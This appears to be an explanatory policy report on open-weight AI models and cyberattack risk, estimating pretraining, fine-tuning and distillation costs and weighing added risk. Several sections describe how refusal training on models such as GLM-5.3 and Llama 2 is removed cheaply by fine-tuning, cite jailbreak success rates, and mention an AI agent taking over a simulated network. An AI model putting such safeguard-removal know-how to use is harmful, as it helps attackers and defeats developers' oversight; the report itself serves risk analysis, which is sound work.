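# Open-weight AI models and cyberattacks: the cost of training, the cost of fine-tuning, and the evidence of added risk

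## Open weights, fine-tuning and the worry about cyberattacks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a finished model, has typically cost under 1% as much as the original training, according to an estimate in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Some researchers worry about that difference in cost because a model that writes good software can also help someone break into it. How much help attackers actually get, and how much of it they would have had anyway, is harder to determine than these costs.

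### Where the weights come from

Most of these systems are foundation models, large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Each model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between units. They determine how the layers turn a prompt into an answer. When the model gets something wrong in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better next time.

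The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, code and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding it for producing them. The developer also trains it at this stage to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a break-in.

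Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller amount of data. Developers use it during post-training, so the two terms overlap. The concern about misuse is that anyone with a published model's weights can also fine-tune it, for any purpose. The refusals learned in post-training are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of programming, so anyone who can modify the weights can change either.

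### What a developer gives up

The public can use a closed model only through its developer's service. This lets the developer monitor requests, block some of them, ban accounts and replace the model with a corrected version for everyone at once. Trained refusals are therefore only one of the developer's safeguards against misuse. The others run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply when someone runs released weights elsewhere.

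Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list the controls a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, spot a pattern of abuse, trace an incident to its source or revoke anyone's access. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The list deserves some weight because its co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

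Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not people who already have a copy and can pass it on. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, reports that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which to withdraw anything. Copies can also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Before publishing the full weights of its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI had the model tested by vetted security partners and finished its own safety evaluations.

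The contrast between open and closed models is not clear-cut. Users also talk closed models out of their refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers have used to override safeguards. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models need so much computing power and expertise. But they add that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model, which people without those skills can then download.

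Openness also has benefits that a closed service can't offer. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone else, and outside researchers can examine the weights directly. Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems and keep using it regardless of what a supplier decides. Any assessment of the added risk has to consider these benefits too.

### An attack is a chain of steps

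Being able to hack is quite different from being able to carry out a cyberattack, though the two are easily confused. An attacker has to find a way in, build a tool that exploits it, deliver the tool to the target, move through the network and then profit, for instance by stealing data or demanding a ransom.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that somebody could use to violate its security rules. The US standards institute NIST lists over a dozen variants of this definition, which differ mostly in how much they include in the system. An exploit is code or input that uses such a weakness to do something the system's owner did not permit.

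Fixing a software flaw can reveal it to attackers. Chrome's source code is largely public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it. Chrome's *The Chromium Chronicle #32* calls this period the "patch gap" and warns that attackers use it to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. The danger continues after the update ships, because some people don't install it. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* says attacks on those users get easier and cheaper once a fix is out. A model that reads code quickly could plausibly help attackers work out flaws from their fixes, even if it never discovered a new flaw.

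Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, gave the standard description of a whole attack in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divided an intrusion into seven stages and called the sequence a kill chain. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) later roughly estimated the cost of the stages in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take for a median Google security expert to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the Equifax data breach, without AI.

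| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and chooses targets | 19% |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into something deliverable | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target, by email for example | 8% |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a software flaw or a deceived user | 10% |
| Installation | Plants a lasting way back in | 3% |
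| Command and control | Opens a channel for steering the compromised machine | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | 18% |

If a model made weaponization free, the attacker would still face about 64% of the original cost by these figures. If exploitation were free as well, a little over half would remain. The estimates are rough (one attack, SolarWinds, accounts for much of the last row), and they apply to a skilled professional. They understate the help to someone who could not have built the exploit however much they spent, because a missing step stops the whole attack.

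Hutchins and colleagues were optimistic about defence because an intruder has to succeed at every stage of the chain, so one working defence anywhere can stop the attempt. Even a new exploit fails if the attacker delivers it through infrastructure that the defender already blocks. But their argument relies on attackers reusing tools and infrastructure because replacing everything each time costs too much. If AI made replacements cheap, defenders would lose part of this advantage.

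Tests of hacking skill differ in how much of this chain they cover, which matters when interpreting a score. A capture-the-flag challenge is a contained puzzle in which the solver breaks into something to recover a hidden string, the flag. It usually tests one or a few skills. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must combine several steps. One of the ranges in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) imitates a technology company, with about 20 machines in seven network segments and common weaknesses such as default passwords and passwords shared between services. An attacking agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, took over this range when nobody was defending it. Even that exercise starts partway along the chain, after a supposed initial breach.

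### The argument from cheap fine-tuning

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) made an early and careful case in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that cheap modification of published models could be dangerous.

1. **Cost.** Pretraining a capable model is prohibitively expensive for most people, and will remain so for years.
2. **Cost.** Publishing the weights removes that expense for everyone, because anyone can start from the finished model.
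3. **Cost.** Fine-tuning needs far less computing power, data and expertise than pretraining, and research keeps making it cheaper and easier to share among many people.
4. **Harm.** Fine-tuning can turn a published model into one that helps with an attack, by removing its safeguards or by adding skills.
5. **Harm.** Some groups already want to attack. If attacking gets cheaper while its appeal stays the same, more of them will find it worthwhile.
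6. **Harm.** Cheaper fine-tuning does not help defenders deter or punish attackers enough to cancel this out.
7. **Harm.** As more groups pool resources to build capable models, testing and oversight will struggle to keep up.

So hazards may increase. The authors use "hazard" narrowly, to mean how severe and widespread the sources of harm are. In the formula they adopt, risk is hazard multiplied by exposure (how much of the danger reaches people) and by vulnerability (here, how badly it hurts them). They leave exposure and vulnerability for later work, so a rise in hazard does not by itself establish a rise in risk.

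The cost premises had good support even in 2023. For premise 3, Chan and colleagues cite low-rank adaptation, a method that cut the number of parameters adjusted when fine-tuning GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand, with little apparent loss in performance. On sharing, they cite an experiment in which training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

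One objection to premise 1 is that algorithms are improving, so people will soon be able to pretrain an equally good model cheaply from scratch, and publication changes little. In response, Chan and colleagues consider a $100 million model and assume that the cost of matching it halves every nine months, a rate borrowed from research on computer vision. The cost after *t* months is then $100 million × 0.5^(*t*/9), which falls to $1,000 after about 150 months, or roughly twelve years. If the cost halved twice as fast, this would still take about six years. On either assumption, publication brings the date forward by years that society could otherwise have spent preparing.

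The premises about harm are weaker, and premise 4 contains two claims. Chan and colleagues thought removing safeguards was likely to be extremely cheap and to need no rare data. They were much less sure that a malicious group could find the data to add a dangerous skill. This distinction matters more now than it did then. If a published model is already good at hacking, an attacker only needs to remove its safeguards. Otherwise, the argument depends on whether the attacker can find the data to teach it that skill.

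The argument's worked example is a small non-state group planning a chemical attack, but the authors say their reasoning covers other attacks if suitable training data exist. That condition looks easier to meet for hacking, since plenty of code is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI is particularly good at finding vulnerabilities in public code because of large training datasets.

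Premise 6 applies less well to cyberattacks. In the chemical case, the defenders are governments that have to identify and punish attackers, and better fine-tuning helps little with either task. Computer defenders can also find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Chan and colleagues note that cheaper fine-tuning could speed up automated vulnerability finding, so total harm might fall even if attacks became more common. They leave open which effect would be larger. That is probably the crucial question for cyberattacks, because the world could end up no worse off even if premises 1 to 5 are all true.

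### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets a person do something they couldn't do before, from throughput uplift, which lets them do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already allow. It can be very large, because "marginal" here means "additional" rather than "small".

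A model might give a novice a great deal of uplift and still add little risk, if the same novice could get equal help from a model published last year. Closed models are harder to use as a baseline, because the developer may notice the novice and close the account. Researchers have a six-step framework for making such comparisons, and applying it properly takes more evidence than a test score.

The comparison can also mislead because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Each small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total grows large. NTIA points out that researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might therefore arrive only after its weights are out, when nobody can recall them.

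## What it costs to train a frontier model

Chan and colleagues assumed that few people could afford to pretrain a capable model. That is still true in 2026, but the cost depends on whether one counts only the pretraining run or also the computing used for research. Renting enough chips to pretrain a leading Chinese open-weight model costs roughly $10 million. Before releasing that model, the company that developed it was already spending over $200 million a year on computing for research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

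### From operations to dollars

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining it predicts each token from the ones before it. Every weight that takes part costs about six arithmetic operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. This gives a simple estimate of the total:

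operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (another name for weights) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. The estimate is a little low for long texts because it omits the computation needed to compare tokens with one another.

*N* can be much smaller than a model's advertised size. Many large open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", in which a layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 256 of these blocks in most layers, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers AI chips. Z.ai lists the GLM-5 family at 744 billion parameters, with about 40 billion active for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate the cost by a factor of nearly 19.

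To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, use this equation:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

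GLM-5.3 is a good example because it is one of the strongest models with public weights. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and cites the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) for the family. That report gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. The base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may have been trained on a different number of tokens, so the calculation below estimates the cost of training a model of this size, not what Z.ai spent.

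1. 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) comes to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.8 million hours.
3. At $2 an hour, those hours cost $9.5 million.

The speed in step 2 is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, the chip Denain and Wu assume in their estimates. The $2 price is close to the going rate. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of an AI-assisted biology project, used the same figure as an approximate median on-demand price for the project's chips. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation of 15% to 35%, and prices from $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges, the same run would cost about $8 million to $38 million.

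Training time depends on how many chips the developer can get. Ten thousand would finish the run in about 20 days. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosures about its data centres to estimate the company's capacity at around 1.7 million H100-class chips. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800. If OpenAI could use all of that capacity for this run without losing efficiency, training would take under three hours.

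### What the price of a final run leaves out

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, but many commentators quoted it as the cost of building the model and compared it with the whole budgets of American companies.

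The V3 report can also be used to check the method above. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the method predicts about 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pretraining. The prediction is close for such a crude method, but the gap suggests that the $9.5 million estimate is slightly low. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, that run would cost about $11 million.

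Exploration is the largest omitted cost that anyone has measured. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their own estimates of the cost of the companies' final runs, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

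| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

For each dollar Z.ai spent on final runs, it spent about seven on other research computing. These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The figures for final runs also cover every model a company released in the matching period. Still, the share spent on final runs would have to be several times higher than estimated to make up most of the spending.

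The $9.5 million also excludes post-training, which is a serious gap for hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the formula gives the same cost for both. Yet GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai attributes the whole gain to post-training and wrote that the skill grew faster than it had expected. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Each operation costs more in this kind of training than in pretraining, because the model spends so much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently.

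Staff are also a large expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. These models are old, and the proportions may have shifted as computing budgets have grown. Developers also pay for data. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter analysis of Z.ai's progress, describes a growing trade in which American data companies sell training tasks to Chinese developers, though nobody seems to know how large it is.

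An estimate based on rental prices can also be too high, because those prices have to cover the owner's profit and most leading developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on the depreciation of purchased hardware. A company that owns its chips may pay less than $9.5 million for the run, but it first has to raise the money for a data centre.

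### Closed and open-weight models compared

Developers of closed models seldom publish *N* and *D*, so outsiders estimate the number of operations from other evidence, such as the chips a company had or its executives' statements. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a figure it marks as speculative, and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers of open-weight models publish more of this information. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

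The table converts all of these to dollars using the same speed and price as the worked example. The dollar figures are illustrations and don't come from any developer's accounts.

| Model | Weights | Operations | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $210 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Closed | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | $47 million |
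| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Open | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | $9.5 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Open | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |

Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet agrees with a note from Anthropic, reproduced by Willison (2025), which says the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The note is only limited confirmation, because Epoch AI used comments of that kind to make its estimate. Anthropic also said in the note that it expected its later models to be much bigger. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost data up to July 2026 and reports that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. The data cover only some models, so other runs may have cost more.

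Grok 4's estimated training cost is about 50 times DeepSeek V4-Pro's. Some of that gap arises because Epoch AI's totals can include post-training, which the formula leaves out. The largest open-weight models are also catching up in size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pretraining would have cost about $29 million.

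Total spending differs far more between companies than the cost of a single training run does. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are an upper limit on the cost of developing models.

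### Costs at the frontier and behind it

The cost of training a leading model is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). The amount of computation is growing faster, by a factor of 5 a year, but AI chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, which implies that cost grows by a factor of about 3.4 (5 ÷ 1.49). An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The difference may mean that cost growth has sped up, or only that the estimates cover different models and years.

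Meanwhile, any given level of ability is getting cheaper, though most of the evidence is about the price of using a model rather than training one. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Other methods give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 on another. These figures are useful for estimating the cost of running an agent all day, but they are little help in working out who can afford to train a model.

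There is less direct evidence on training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims about a 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Roughly, this means that reaching the same level of ability takes 40% as much computation as before. Together with the 49% improvement in chips, this would have cut the cost of training to a fixed level by a factor of about 3.7 in a year. That figure is only a plausible value, because it relies on one developer's comparison of two of its own models.

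A factor of 3.7 a year falls between the two rates that Chan and colleagues assumed, which are equivalent to factors of 2.5 and 6.3. At 3.7, the cost of matching their $100 million model would fall to $1,000 in almost nine years, and the cost of matching the $9.5 million run would do so in seven. So the gap between what a company and an individual can train should last for years, unless progress in training methods speeds up a great deal.

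By these figures, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leader every year but keeps passing capability levels that the leader reached earlier. The gap may matter most for business, but absolute capability matters at least as much for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a better one exists.

These trends don't fully explain GLM-5.3's performance. At 3.7 times a year, it would take over three years for $10 million to buy what a $690 million run had bought, and GLM-5.3 took less time than that. In Z.ai's own comparison, it scored 88.2 on the coding benchmark Terminal Bench 2.1, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both current models at the time. It was further behind on several other tests. Post-training must be part of the explanation, and learning from the leaders' models may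 be another part.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the developer asks the teacher many questions and trains the student to give the same answers. This provides worked examples of good reasoning or code without paying experts to write them. In another version, the student makes its own attempts, and the developer uses the teacher's predictions to correct them.

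Companies often distill their own models. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one, and Z.ai used distillation between the stages of GLM-5's post-training to keep the model from losing skills it had gained earlier. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's closed model, which the competitor's terms of service usually forbid.

Collecting the outputs is cheap. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, the answers would cost about $650,000 at $25 per million tokens, the list price The Decoder gives for Claude Opus 4.6. They would amount to less than 0.1% of the 28.5 trillion tokens used to train GLM-5. Distillation on this scale could therefore replace some expensive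 data and experiments in post-training, but the student model would still need a strong base model.

The evidence against particular Chinese companies varies in quality. Anthropic's disclosure is the most direct evidence because Anthropic could see the traffic on its own service, although it competes with the companies it accused. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Testers at Andon Labs found that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text, which is now common on the web.

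DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-generated text. This denial covers only R1 and does not address Anthropic's later disclosure.

Even if all the accusations are true, distillation may not explain much of the progress, and Interconnects argues that it is not the major factor. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to reinforcement learning with more varied tasks and more computing, and a developer can't get the systems for running that training by copying a rival's answers. The newsletter gives more weight to timing. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the public comparison is between a new Chinese model and an older American one. The newsletter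 concedes that Chinese developers could be using simple, published methods to extract the reasoning of closed models at scale.

A developer that learns what works from its rivals should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending on research computing. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share also drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound. Three companies are too few to show whether learning from rivals reduces the need for experiments. Distillation probably makes it cheaper to catch up, but nobody has measured well by how much.

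### Whom the cost keeps out

Training from scratch is out of reach for individuals, small criminal groups and most businesses. A successful ransomware gang might be able to find $10 million for chips, but it would also need trillions of tokens of prepared data, engineers who have managed large training runs, and money for the runs that fail. The result would be a general-purpose model, though the gang only wants help breaking into computer systems.

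Governments and well-funded companies do not face this obstacle. South Korea's government is backing a national effort to build foundation models, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the resulting models, which has 688 billion parameters. Its developers planned to use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, or about 860,000 chip-hours. Even at $5 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $4.3 million. The number of organisations that can afford much larger runs is probably growing. Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. GLM-5's pretraining used less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, which is a problem for laws that single out models by their training computation.

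The cost barrier protects the public only while everyone who can pay to train a capable model keeps its weights private. Suppose ten developers each have a model with a given level of hacking skill, and each has a 20% chance of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real developers watch each other, so the true figure would differ, but it can't be lower than the chance that the most willing developer publishes. Interconnects reaches a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3, arguing that Z.ai's monitoring of its own service matters little if Z.ai or someone else is about to release a model of that strength.

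Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to repeat the training, the experiments behind it or the hiring. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, though many were probably automated or repeated. Users still have to pay for the hardware to run the model and for any further training. Most people don't own a machine that can run a model of this size, but they can rent one.

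## What it costs to modify and run released weights

Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs roughly $1,200 to $4,400 in rented computing, compared with about $10 million to pretrain a model of its size. A rented server that can hold a compressed copy costs around $16 an hour, so running the model for about three days costs $1,200, as much as the low estimate for modifying it. Many users pay for neither the modification nor a server, because other people have already published modified copies and hosting companies sell access by the token.

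### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

The formula for pretraining also applies to fine-tuning, because each token takes the same amount of computation. Suppose someone fine-tunes GLM-5.3, which has about 40 billion active parameters, on 10 million tokens, or roughly 80 novels' worth of text.

1. 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.
2. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 6,000 seconds, or about 1.7 hours.
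3. At $2 an hour, that costs about $3.30.

Pretraining on 28.5 trillion tokens takes 2.85 million times as much computation as fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text.

The job would actually cost more than $3.30, mainly because of the memory it needs. The chip in this example has 80 gigabytes. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters, which fill about 1,490 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The model uses only 40 billion of them per token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because the next token may need different ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store a correction for each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. A common setup takes 16 bytes per parameter in total, or 11.9 terabytes for this model. That would fill about 150 chips, and passing data between them would slow the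 work.

People also rarely get a fine-tuning run right the first time. They have to prepare the data, try several versions and test each one for damage. Loading and testing the model can take longer than training it on so little text.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation avoids most of the extra memory that fine-tuning otherwise needs by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to add to them. Chan and colleagues cited it as a reason to expect cheaper fine-tuning.

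Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and ordinary fine-tuning can adjust each one separately. Low-rank adaptation trains two thin matrices instead: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid again, so the user can add the result to the original:

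new matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

Together, *A* and *B* have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many as *W*. The number 16 is the rank. Whatever values training gives the entries, the correction can shift the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions out of a possible 4,096. A higher rank allows more varied changes but requires training more numbers.

If the same proportion held across GLM-5.3, the user would train about 6 billion numbers instead of 744 billion. The whole job would need about 1,600 gigabytes of memory, which fits on 20 chips rather than 150. Computation falls by only about a third, because the training algorithm still has to run every token through the whole network and trace the errors back. It skips only the corrections to the original weights.

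The correction is also easy to share. At two bytes per number, it would take up about 12 gigabytes, so anyone who already had the original model could download someone else's correction in minutes.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining. It trains the model to decline certain requests but doesn't erase the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Undoing the refusals therefore only requires changing how the model responds, which takes much less work than teaching it a skill.

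*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to powerful models, reviews several experiments and describes trained safety behaviour as "shallow and cheaply reversible" when weights are available. In one experiment, even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could therefore accidentally weaken its safeguards.

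When Anthropic's staff modified the weights of GLM-5.3, the share of clearly harmful requests it refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's findings. The model's score on science questions did not drop, which is good evidence that it kept its general knowledge, but those questions don't test hacking ability. The programmer jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, expects modified copies to be slightly worse at hacking than the originals. That would probably not deter an attacker whose alternative is a model that refuses to help.

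### The price of removing safeguards

Researchers have published the cost of removing models' safety training since 2023, when Lermen and colleagues did so with Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used low-rank adaptation and spent less than $200 on computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Around the same time, another team spent less than $0.20 to override the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Both models are far behind today's, so these prices are mainly of historical interest.

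*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the 20-cent result to argue that restricting the release of weights doesn't address the real weakness, which is shared by any model that customers can fine-tune. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that closed models are vulnerable too but describes removing safeguards as far cheaper when the weights are public. Of the two prices, however, the one for the closed model was lower, because OpenAI's customers paid only for a little training on hardware the company was already running, whereas Lermen and colleagues had to pay for chips that could hold a large model. The stronger argument for keeping weights closed is that the developer can inspect a customer's training data, test the modified model and withdraw the fine-tuning service.

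Press accounts put the cost of modifying GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, a figure from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Vonk explains that this is an estimate, given in a footnote, for a team that has done the job before and would need about 600 chip-hours. Anthropic's own team used about 2,200 chip-hours, worth roughly $4,400. Both figures work out to $2 per chip-hour, so they cover the chips but not the team's pay. A week of a skilled engineer's time could easily cost more than $1,200.

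Anthropic used over a thousand times as many chip-hours as the ideal fine-tuning example. The two jobs were different, so the numbers needn't match, but the gap shows that the formula alone is a poor guide to a real bill. Even 2,200 chip-hours would take only about four days on 24 chips, and 600 chip-hours would take about one day.

The table compares both sums with the cost of developing the model. The pretraining figure is the earlier estimate for a model of this size.

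| Developer's expense | Amount | Multiple of $1,200 | Multiple of $4,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | $9.5 million | 7,900 | 2,200 |
| Z.ai's research computing, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 180,000 | 49,000 |

Removing the safeguards therefore costs between 0.01% and 0.05% as much as pretraining, well under the 1% ceiling that *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* gave for typical fine-tuning. It is an even smaller share of the full training cost, because the $9.5 million for pretraining leaves out post-training.

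The ratio for Llama 2 was similar. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.2 million at the speed and price used here. Lermen and colleagues spent at most $200, so the ratio is at least about 6,000 to 1. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that three years of work on safety training have made refusals more expensive to remove, relative to the cost of the model.

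Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a rival's safeguards can be removed at a low price. But outsiders had already shown that removing them was not hard. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. jyn describes a modified copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash whose makers say it refused none of a standard set of harmful requests.

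Anyone who downloads a copy that someone else has modified pays nothing for the modification. But they have to trust a stranger's work, since a careless modification can damage the model's skills and the makers' own test results may overstate how well it works. Some users don't need a modified copy. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The technique that succeeded in 64% of tests didn't change the weights.

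The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Tse and colleagues pointed out that once someone has modified a model, others can download it. The skill and the $1,200 therefore matter only to people who want a modification nobody has shared.

### Fitting the model into memory

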